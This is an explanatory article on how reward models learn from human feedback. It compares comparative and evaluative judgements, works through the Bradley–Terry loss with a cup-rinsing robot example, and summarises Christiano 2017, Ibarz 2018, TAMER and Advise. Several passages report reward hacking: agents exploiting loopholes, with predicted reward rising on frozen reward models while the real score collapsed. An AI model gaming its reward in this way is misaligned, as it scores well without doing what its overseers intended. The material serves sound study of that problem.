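# Comparative and evaluative human feedback for reward models, and the cost of labelling multi-step instructions

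## What a reward model is and two ways to judge behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for what it does, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Traditionally, a programmer writes the formula that calculates the reward. A reward model is a neural network that replaces this formula and is trained to match the judgements of people who have looked at samples of the agent's behaviour. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form dates back to 2011 work on agents that learn from preferences, though most people know it from language models.

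People can judge behaviour in two ways. In comparative feedback, also called preference feedback, they see two or more behaviours and say which is best. In evaluative feedback, they see a single behaviour and say how good it is, using a tick, a grade or a score.

### One robot and one instruction

Suppose someone tells a household robot, "take the cup from the table, rinse it and put it on the shelf". Many times a second, the robot's software takes in an observation, such as a camera image and the joint angles, and sends out an action, such as a small arm movement. The policy is the rule that picks the action, and is now usually a neural network. A trajectory is the full record of what the robot observed and did in a run. A segment, or clip, is a continuous stretch of a trajectory, such as two seconds at the tap.

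Rewards attach to single steps. The return adds them up over a segment or a whole trajectory. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where τ is the trajectory, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Say the robot earns 1 when the cup leaves the table, 1 when water has run over it, 1 when it comes to rest on the shelf, and 0 at every other step. With γ = 1 a complete run has a return of 3, and a run that skips the sink has a return of 2. With γ = 0.99 a point earned at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a point earned at step 0, which matters for an instruction whose last part comes late. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, that is, the highest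 average over the situations the robot may meet.

### Why the reward is hard to write

Those three points were easy to state in English but are harder to turn into code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear what that function would be. A camera doesn't output a variable for whether a cup has been rinsed. In a simulator the programmer can often read such a variable directly, so Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, consider rewards of this kind practical mainly in simulation or in rooms full of instruments.

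Simple substitutes can reward the wrong behaviour. If the robot earns its first point every time the cup leaves the table, a policy that repeatedly lifts the cup and sets it down will outscore one that takes it to the sink. This is called reward hacking, where an agent exploits a loophole to score highly without doing what anyone wanted. Intermediate points are useful because an agent that gets no reward until the cup is on the shelf has little to learn from, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that adding them often makes such loopholes more likely. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) still describe the hand-made rewards used on real robots as complex, brittle and the product of long trial and error.

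The robot's owner will also make other requests. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example "to set a cup down near you". A reward for this request must account for every way of wording it and every way of fulfilling it, ignore the cup's colour, and define "near". Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, argue more generally that to reward an agent for following instructions, the designer must build a full interpreter of the instruction language that can check any sentence against any state of the world. Their example is "build an L-like shape from red blocks". Many arrangements satisfy it, since the L can be anywhere and point in any direction, and the blue blocks don't matter. The robot's cup instruction also requires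 the actions to happen in order, so a robot that shelves the cup, takes it down again, rinses it and leaves it in the sink has failed, even though it performed all three actions.

The owner could instead show the robot what to do, but learning from demonstrations requires someone who can perform the task well, and the robot then struggles to do better than its teacher. Judging behaviour takes less skill, because a person who could never steer a robot arm can still see whether the cup got rinsed.

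### The loop

In principle that person could sit beside the robot and supply every reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues rule this out on cost, because the learning systems they have in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The learner would also have to wait for each answer, and people find it hard to hand out consistent numbers step after step. A reward model gets round all this by learning from a sample of judgements and then scoring the rest of the experience without further help. The procedure goes like this:

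1. The current policy acts in the environment, a real kitchen or a simulated one, and the system stores the trajectories.
2. The system picks some of them, whole or cut into segments, and shows them to a human judge. The judge's answers go into a dataset.
3. Training adjusts the reward model until its numbers fit the answers as well as possible. For comparisons the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores.
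4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm takes the reward model's output as the reward and changes the policy so as to raise the predicted return.

The cycle then starts again with the new policy, or the four parts run side by side, as in the system that Christiano and colleagues built. The cycle repeats because a reward model is based on the behaviour that judges have seen. The Interactive Agents Team call most human annotation for reinforcement learning, including their own, "expensive, dynamic, and *local*", where "local" means that the resulting model is a useful guide only to behaviour close to the current policy's. If the early robot never reached the sink, no judge has seen it rinse anything, and the model's scores for rinsing are guesses. People therefore have to repeat step 2, which contains all the human work, in every round.

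### Two questions for the judge

Suppose the robot makes two runs. In run A, it picks up the cup, rinses it and leaves it on the counter under the shelf. In run B, it carries the cup straight from the table to the shelf without rinsing it.

A judge who gives comparative feedback watches both runs and says which is better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines this feedback as a mapping from a pair of segments to one of three values: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Some systems, including that of Christiano and colleagues, also let the judge say that the two cannot be compared, and leave those pairs out of the data. A judge who gives evaluative feedback watches run A alone and says how good it is. The same paper defines this as a mapping from one target to a number, and its experiments use a scale from 1 to 10. A simple rating of good or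 bad is also common.

Suppose the judge prefers A to B, and in a separate session gives A a 6 and B a 4. The scores suggest that both runs failed, which the preference does not show. They also imply the ranking, provided that the judge applied the same standard to both. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a judgement of one behaviour in isolation has no built-in reference point, so the judge has to keep the standard steady unaided. A comparison has a reference point but requires two behaviours that are similar enough to compare. If the only marks available are "success" and "failure", both runs are marked as failures and the data does not record the judge's preference for A.

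Kaufmann and colleagues hold that pairwise comparisons are generally easier for people to make than evaluative judgements, a view that *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* cites as a widespread assumption. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which describes a platform for collecting several kinds of feedback, says instead that evaluative feedback can be less demanding.

A reward model trained only on comparisons between runs still gives a score to a single run, because the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numerical reward.

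In a loose sense every score is a comparison, because a judge who has watched forty runs will score the next one partly from memory of the others. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, count feedback as relative only when the judge explicitly contrasts examples in an immediate shared context. By that rule, the score of 6 for run A is evaluative, even if the judge had other runs in mind.

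### The word "evaluative"

The literature uses "evaluative" in at least three ways. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) uses it narrowly, for feedback that a trainer gives in real time while watching the agent. In its simplest form, this feedback is one number for how desirable an observed action is. TAMER and COACH are methods that use this kind of feedback. The survey covers preferences between trajectory segments under a separate heading, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) keeps the same division.

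Others use the word broadly, for any judgement of one behaviour on its own, whether the behaviour is long or short and whether the judgement is made live or afterwards. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents an interface for collecting feedback, applies it to entire episodes as well as single steps. The Interactive Agents Team treat it as another name for judging a single trajectory, but add that in practice people usually give such feedback on single state-action pairs.

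A third, wider use of "evaluative" also includes comparisons. Metz and colleagues and Kaufmann and colleagues both classify feedback by the person's intent, and someone who compares two runs intends to assess the robot, not to instruct it or describe a rule. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it leaves no separate word for judging one behaviour rather than comparing two. From here on, "evaluative" has the middle sense: a judgement of a single behaviour, which can be any length and either live or recorded.

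### Whole runs and single steps

The narrow use is misleading because it combines two properties in one word. A live mark on an action judges one behaviour without comparing it to another, and it judges a single step rather than a whole run. These properties are independent, and Kaufmann and colleagues list them as separate attributes of feedback. Arity is how many instances the judge considers at once, and granularity is how long a stretch of behaviour each instance covers. Combining them gives four cases, shown here as questions about the robot.

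| | Whole run | Single step |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Which of runs A and B carried out the instruction better? | The robot has just picked up the cup. Is it better to turn towards the sink or towards the shelf? |
| Evaluative | How well did run A carry out the instruction, from 1 to 10? | The robot has just closed its gripper on the cup. Was that action good or bad? |

Researchers have used all four. Some early work on preferences collected comparisons of whole trajectories, and some collected comparisons of individual actions. Some evaluative systems learn from a success-or-failure label for the outcome, and others learn from good-or-bad labels for single state-action pairs. Segments fall between whole trajectories and single actions. For example, Christiano and colleagues showed their judges clips lasting one to two seconds.

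Whichever question the judge answers, the length of the stretch being judged involves a trade-off. If the judge labels the whole of run B a "failure", the label does not identify the missing rinse as the fault. The learning algorithm has to work out from many labels which steps earned or lost the judgement on the whole, a problem called credit assignment. A bad mark when the robot turned away from the sink would locate the fault at once, but marking every step of every run is tedious and can deprive the judge of context. Someone who sees only the arm moving towards the shelf cannot tell whether the cup has been under the tap, and a two-second clip may not show this either.

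A few methods in the table are hard to classify as evaluative or comparative. The Interactive Agents Team asked raters to mark moments in a single recording where the agent made progress or went backwards. The question put to the rater is evaluative, since it concerns only one run, but the mathematics is comparative because the training procedure treats each mark as a preference between an earlier and a later moment of that run.

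### Judgements that depend on an instruction

Run B fails as a response to "take the cup from the table, rinse it and put it on the shelf", but it is a perfect response to "put the cup on the shelf". The video is the same in both cases, so a label without its instruction is of little use once a robot has more than one task. Language-annotated feedback is a human judgement tied to the instruction it concerns, sometimes with a written explanation such as "it never went to the sink". The Interactive Agents Team's marks are of this kind. In one recording, a person asks the agent to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. With that request in view, raters marked picking up the roll as progress and dropping it on the floor as a step back.

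The reward model then needs the instruction as a second input. Such an instruction-conditioned reward model computes a score R(τ, c) for trajectory τ and instruction c, instead of R(τ). Bahdanau and colleagues used a network to estimate the probability that the current state of the world fulfilled the instruction, and the agent received a reward of 1 whenever the estimate exceeded one half. The network learned from expert examples of finished tasks, with the agent's own attempts as counterexamples, and no human graded the attempts. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) also learned rewards that depend on a command, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrated behaviour. A system can therefore condition rewards on language without learning from human judgements, and vice versa.

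The reward models of Lee and colleagues are a recent example for robots. They take the video of a whole episode and the instruction, and return a progress score from 1 to 5. To obtain examples of failure without new footage, the researchers paired videos of successful episodes with instructions that the robot had not carried out.

To judge whether a robot followed an instruction with several parts, a reward model may also need the history of the run. A model that sees one state at a time can judge whether a builder made an L of red blocks, because the finished L shows everything relevant. But a cup on a shelf looks much the same whether or not it has been rinsed. In their 2026 survey of progress models for robots, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat progress as dependent on earlier actions, on which subgoals are complete, and on whether the robot has since undone any of them. They also observe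 that language, which most of these models use to state the goal, can leave physical details open, especially as tasks grow longer and more compositional. An instruction to rinse a cup, for example, leaves open how much water counts as a rinse, so two conscientious judges may give the same run different marks.

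## Comparative feedback: turning choices between clips into a reward

The learning algorithm needs a numerical reward at every step, but a judge comparing two clips only picks one over the other. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found a way to turn these choices into rewards, and later researchers have largely copied their method.

### From a choice to a reward

Their judges viewed two clips of the agent on a web page. Clips of simulated robots lasted 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task), and clips of Atari games lasted 1.7 seconds (25 time steps). The judge pressed an arrow key to give one of four answers: the left clip is better, the right clip is better, they tie, or "can't tell".

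Judges received written instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they could see. Atari judges were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and how many lives it had left. Each task came with a short guide. The guide for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, put movement to the right first and used height to break ties. Atari judges also had to play the game for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about.

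The system stores each answer except "can't tell" as a pair of clips, A and B, with a label μ that splits a weight of 1 between them. If the judge prefers A, then μ(A) = 1 and μ(B) = 0. A tie gives each clip 0.5.

The reward model takes one observation and one action and outputs a number. Adding its outputs over a clip gives the clip's predicted return, R(A) or R(B), with no discounting inside the clip. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the two returns into the probability that a judge prefers A:

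P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Only the difference between the returns matters. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored pairs, as small as possible:

loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A over B) + μ(B) ln P(B over A)]

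Suppose the robot holds the cup under running water in clip A and carries it towards the sink in clip B. The current reward model gives A a return of 2.0 and B a return of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If the judge chooses A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the judge chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training makes a larger correction. A tie gives a loss of 0.81, which training can reduce only by bringing the two returns closer.

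Because the return is a plain sum, choosing A pushes up the predicted reward at all 25 steps of A by the same amount and pushes it down at every step of B, so the correction does not single out any moment of the clip. The model can learn that the water matters only by training on many pairs, in which clips with running water tend to be chosen whatever else they contain. This is the credit assignment problem, and short clips keep it small.

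### Making it work with few labels

The plain formula has trouble with careless judges. When one clip is far better than the other, it puts the probability of the wrong answer close to zero, while real people press the wrong key at a rate that never falls to zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, who reused the design, write the corrected probability as

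P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

In the example, 0.73 becomes 0.71. The correction matters more for lopsided pairs, as this table of losses shows.

| Predicted returns | Judge's answer | Loss without the error term | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.0 | A is better | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 2.0 and 1.0 | B is better | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 11.0 and 1.0 | A is better | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 11.0 and 1.0 | B is better | 10.00 | 2.99 |

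Without the error term, one wrong answer on an obvious pair would add as much to the loss as dozens of ordinary answers, and training would distort the reward model to fit it.

A reward model can also easily memorise a few hundred or a few thousand labels. The 2017 system held back about 37% of the pairs to check for this and adjusted the strength of its regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, according to the result. It also trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the pairs. It normalised each model's output and used the average as the reward.

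The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show the judge. It drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show, used each of the three models to predict which clip a judge would prefer, and showed the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would go to the judge ahead of one with 0.74, 0.73 and 0.72. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no gain over random picking and dropped the ensemble.

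Finally, the system rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the reinforcement learning algorithm. This is common practice, but there was a particular reason to do it here because the choices between clips do not determine the zero point of the reward scale.

### What equal-length clips leave open

Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 to its output at every step. The returns of the two 25-step clips in the example rise from 2.0 and 1.0 to 4.5 and 3.5. The difference is still 1.0 and the predicted probability is still 0.73, so no number of choices between clips of equal length can reveal the constant. If clip B were 50 steps long, its return would rise to 6.0, and the predicted probability of preferring A would drop to 0.18.

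The constant can change which policy scores best when runs differ in length, as they usually do in multi-step tasks. In the cup example, lifting, rinsing and shelving earn one point each. Suppose a complete run takes 600 steps and a run that skips rinsing takes 400, for returns of 3 and 2. If the learned reward is off by −0.01 per step, the returns become −3 and −2, so skipping rinsing scores better. If it is off by +0.01, the complete run scores 9 and the shorter run 6, but a robot that lifts and rinses the cup and then uses up 1,000 steps without shelving it scores 12.

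*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) treats this as one of three cases in which choices based on summed reward may fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, even with unlimited data. Rescaling the reward to an average of zero does not help, because the constant then depends on the average over the behaviour the system has recorded, which is unrelated to how long the task should take.

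Christiano and colleagues had removed all variable-length episodes, so they did not run into the problem. When a simulated robot fell over, it got a penalty and carried on, whereas the standard version of the task would have ended the run. They did this because the timing of an episode's end reveals information about the task. Ibarz and colleagues did the same on Atari. As a result, the agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, never learned to surface for air, because the extra time it could spend shooting outweighed the small penalty for losing the game.

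Choices also give little information about the size of the difference in reward between two clips. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include pairs that link the two through intermediate rewards. In Seaquest, the choices failed to convey how many more points the game gives for bringing a full load of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

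In theory, inconsistency among judges shows how far apart two clips' returns are. If judges pick A over B 73% of the time, the returns differ by 1, and if they pick it 88% of the time, the returns differ by 2. If judges never disagreed or made mistakes, returns of 2 and 1 would produce the same choices as returns of 200 and 100. This absence of noise is another of the three cases in which Knox and colleagues show that identification can fail. The size of a learned reward therefore depends on how often people contradict one another, and on the assumption that they do so in the way the formula describes.

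Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat an ambiguity in the reward as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use, such as the same optimal policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. With γ = 1, the additions over a run sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If all runs start in the same state, and Φ is zero once a run is over, every run's return shifts by the same amount, so comparing whole runs cannot reveal the change and the optimal policy stays the same.

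For example, the cup robot might get an extra 0.5 for picking up the cup and lose 0.5 whenever it puts the cup down. Lifting the cup repeatedly then earns nothing, so the robot can't exploit this bonus as it could a simple reward for each lift. The per-step constant is more dangerous because it doesn't cancel when runs differ in length.

### Do judges add up rewards?

All of this assumes that a judge prefers the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues doubt this, and describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash has not happened, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

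Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret(clip) = V(start) − (return of the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest return still obtainable from a given state. Suppose the robot is holding the unrinsed cup, with two points left to earn. In clip A it moves towards the sink, and in clip B it drops the cup, which breaks. Neither clip completes a part of the instruction, so both have a return of 0 and the summed-reward model predicts a coin toss. The regret of A is 2 − (0 + 2) = 0 and the regret of B is 2 − (0 + 0) = 2. Putting the difference into the same logistic function gives a probability of 0.88 for A.

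Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. The reward functions they learned using regret also led to policies that fitted people's preferences better. But using regret means assuming that judges can recognise good play, which is less plausible when they know little about the task.

The difference matters for long instructions because most short clips from a long task contain no finished part. If judges choose between these clips by whether the robot is heading the right way, a summed-reward model learns something closer to the optimal advantage, a measure of how much worse an action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a system learns this advantage and then uses it as a reward. Christiano and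 colleagues told their contractors to judge only visible events, which can be read as an attempt to make people answer in the way the formula assumes.

### What the fit recovers when the formula is wrong

Some patterns of choices can't be reproduced by any set of scores. Suppose three judges watch runs A, B and C, each of which fails a different part of an instruction. The first judge ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives all three runs the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either run being preferred in every pair, however many times the judges repeat their answers.

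Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some set of scores reproduces the true choice probabilities, the standard loss recovers those probabilities for the pairs that occur in the data, given enough data and a flexible enough model. If no set of scores does, the loss leads to the Bradley–Terry approximation with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. This divergence measures the mismatch between two probability distributions, and here each pair is weighted by how often it occurs. The result therefore depends partly on which pairs the designers chose to show.

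They checked this on artificial data with known probabilities. Where the Bradley–Terry assumption held, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000 cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. Where they deliberately broke the assumption, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points.

The paper also identifies two conditions for learning from few comparisons. One is a large margin, meaning that the true scores are far enough apart that a moderate error does not reverse their order. The other is connectivity, which is roughly how well the comparisons link all the behaviours the model must rank. If judges compared clips at the sink only with each other, and did the same for clips at the shelf, their answers could not be used to rank one group against the other. Using language-model data, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on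 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on one broad collection of instructions. Training data from that same collection gave 82% accuracy. Two datasets focused on safety, which had large margins but low connectivity to the test data, gave 74% and 75%.

Scores from an instruction-conditioned reward model trained on these comparisons also cannot be compared across instructions. Judges compare two runs under the same instruction, so a constant added to every score for that instruction cancels out. A score of 5 for "rinse the cup" and 3 for "put the cup on the shelf" therefore does not mean that the first run was better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics, note that the solution becomes unique once the designer fixes the reward of one reference action. For a robot, this could mean setting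 the score for doing nothing to zero under every instruction.

Choices don't measure how often things happen, either. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, started with a language model that accurately predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. They trained it further on truthful comparisons of which of two described outcomes was nearer to the real one, using the Bradley–Terry loss on the model's own probabilities. This training moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occurred in the simulation. An outcome that never happens can still win such a comparison if it is nearer to the real outcome than the alternative is. With a different loss that took the judge's rule into account, the model learned from the same comparisons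 without this shift. The demonstration covers one task, one model and one artificial judge, and it concerns predictions rather than rewards, but it clearly shows that training on plenty of correct comparisons can still produce wrong probabilities.

### The 2017 results

Despite these gaps, the method worked on the tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried. They used benchmarks with a known reward, hid that reward from the agent, and measured at the end how much of it the agent had earned. For comparison, they also trained agents on labels from a synthetic oracle, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

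On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human labels per task came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward function also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success later. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient on every task but Ant, which uses a four-legged robot. Human labels worked better there because the labellers' instructions were to favour a robot standing upright. The human results come from a single run per task, and on two tasks the judge was one of the researchers.

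The seven Atari games took 5,500 human labels each, and the results were more mixed. Agents trained on synthetic labels matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but not on Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed the one trained on the real score.

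The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward. Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

People took three to five seconds on average to answer, so an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36, based on five hours at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. The estimate covers only the time that people without special skills spent judging clips under two seconds long.

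### Which parts mattered

The researchers tested what each part contributed by changing one at a time and training on synthetic labels. They tried picking pairs at random, using one reward model instead of the ensemble, leaving out the weight penalty, collecting all labels at the start, replacing clips with single frames, and replacing comparisons with true scores. The last three changes are the most informative about human feedback.

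Collecting all the labels at the start worked poorly because they covered only the behaviour of an untrained agent. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The system therefore collected labels throughout training, at a falling rate. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels were for clips of the untrained agent, and the rest were collected as it improved.

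The researchers tested single frames only on the robot tasks, where they would have needed far more comparisons than with clips to reach the same result. Longer clips gave the model more information each, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their judging time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

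That choice suits a robot learning to run, because 1.5 seconds of running shows most of what there is to judge. The cup instruction needs longer clips, because the rinsing and the shelving may be a minute apart. If judging time keeps growing in proportion to clip length, a one-minute clip takes about 40 times as long to judge as a 1.5-second clip, though Christiano and colleagues did not test clips that long.

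The experiment with true scores is the earliest direct test here of comparative against evaluative training signals. An oracle reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied a great deal, which made the totals hard to predict, whereas a comparison needs only their order. On Atari, the researchers had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed that difficulty. The two signals gave clearly different results in these games, but neither was consistently better.

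The scores in this experiment came from a program and had no errors, so the results show only how well a network learns from perfect scores, not whether people can provide good ones. Christiano and colleagues say they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they report no measurement of this. Later studies tested that claim with ratings.

### Adding demonstrations

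A comparison is informative only if the two clips differ in a way that matters. An agent that explores a difficult game at random may never do anything worth preferring, in which case its judges see only pairs of equally useless clips. Ibarz and colleagues tried to fix this by showing the agent how to play before asking anyone to judge it.

The experiments used nine Atari games, including three chosen because they are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate these, then improved through reinforcement learning on a reward model trained on comparisons. In some experiments the system also produced labels automatically by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

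The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 on clips from the initial agent and 6,300 spread over training. Shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most labels came from a synthetic oracle, but contractors judged the clips in a smaller set of experiments. The researchers assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, so the full schedule would take about nine hours of judging per game.

Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and more labels did not help them on Hero. On Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with all 6,800 labels but no demonstrations. The researchers estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Agents trained on both demonstrations and preferences beat those trained by imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and they played better than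 humans on Pong and Enduro.

These failures are relevant to multi-step instructions because in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the player scores rarely and only after a long series of correct moves. Most pairs of clips contain no reward, and the oracle marks them as ties. Judges comparing clips of a robot that has not yet learned to reach the sink would also see mostly pairs with nothing to reward in either clip.

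Ibarz and colleagues also tested the effect of stopping the labelling. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The frozen models did not make learning much easier in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did far worse. Their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed, because they had found loopholes in the reward model. When labelling continued during training, judges saw such exploits soon after they appeared and marked them down, and the researchers found no lasting reward hacking.

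Human judges mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. When the researchers added similar rates of error to synthetic labels, performance hardly changed on most games but got much worse on Montezuma's Revenge. Other failures came from judges who answered carefully but whose goals differed from the game's. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit at the restart. Overall, synthetic feedback worked better than human feedback, which did better only on BeamRider.

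The paper estimates that comparisons yield "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". This fits the labelling rate. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so 750 choices carry at most 750 bits, and an answer that the model could partly predict carries less. In the worked example, where the model already expects A with a probability of 0.73, the answer carries 0.84 bits. If each judgement takes a minute instead of five seconds, the maximum falls to 60 bits an hour. Some later methods try to get more information from the same viewing time, for instance by having judges compare groups of clips.

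Researchers adopted the same loss for language models with little change. The prompt supplies the context, two written responses replace the two clips, and the reward model gives each response a single score. Reinforcement learning then uses that score to train the language model, although a popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the language model to the choices without a separate reward model. In 2026 Zeng and colleagues still present training with a reward model as the standard procedure, and Pukdee and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model the predominant approach to learning from pairwise preferences.

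## Evaluative feedback: turning marks and scores into a reward or a policy

Suppose a trainer is watching the cup robot live. After picking up the cup, the robot turns towards the sink, and the trainer presses a button that records +1. The designer has to decide what that number means. It may confirm that turning to the sink was the correct action. It may be a sample of the marks this trainer tends to give, or a reward for the robot to accumulate, or it may mean only that the robot did better than usual. Each reading leads to a different update rule. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues stress that the convergence of these algorithms depends critically on whether the trainer's feedback matches the reading the designer assumed.

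### A label on the action

In the simplest reading, +1 means "right" and −1 means "wrong". Researchers call methods of this kind policy shaping, and the best-known example is Advise, from 2013. Advise assumes that the trainer gives the correct label with a fixed probability C. For each action a in each state s, it counts the "right" labels, subtracts the "wrong" ones to get Δ, and sets

π(s, a) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

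With C = 0.8, one +1 for turning to the sink gives a value of 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. With C = 0.5 the labels are random, so the value stays at 0.50 however many are given. Zhang and colleagues say Advise outperformed other methods on synthetic feedback because it models error explicitly, and later work confirmed the approach with human trainers.

The formula treats errors as independent, so a trainer who makes the same mistake three times produces the same 0.98 as one who is right three times. It also assumes that "right" means "the best action available". Early in training, a person may praise the robot for setting the cup on the counter because it had been dropping the cup until then. Three such marks make the counter look almost certainly correct, and the trainer must later give three −1 marks to bring the value back to 0.50.

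### A target to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat the mark as a sample from a function in the trainer's head that gives every action in every state a number. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns an estimate Ĥ of this function. When a mark h arrives, the agent updates the weights w of its model:

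error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

w ← w + α × error × f(s, a)

Here f(s, a) is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and α is the step size. The agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ. If the model predicted 0.2 for turning to the sink and the trainer gave +1, the error is 0.8, and a step that corrects half of it raises the prediction to 0.6. If no mark arrives, the model doesn't change, since the trainer may have looked away or be satisfied.

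TAMER chooses the action with the highest predicted mark, without adding up future marks. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before marking it. The approach turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning and removes most of the credit assignment problem. The remaining difficulty is that people respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean, so TAMER spreads each mark over the actions in that window. On a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, a single +1 covers about 18 actions.

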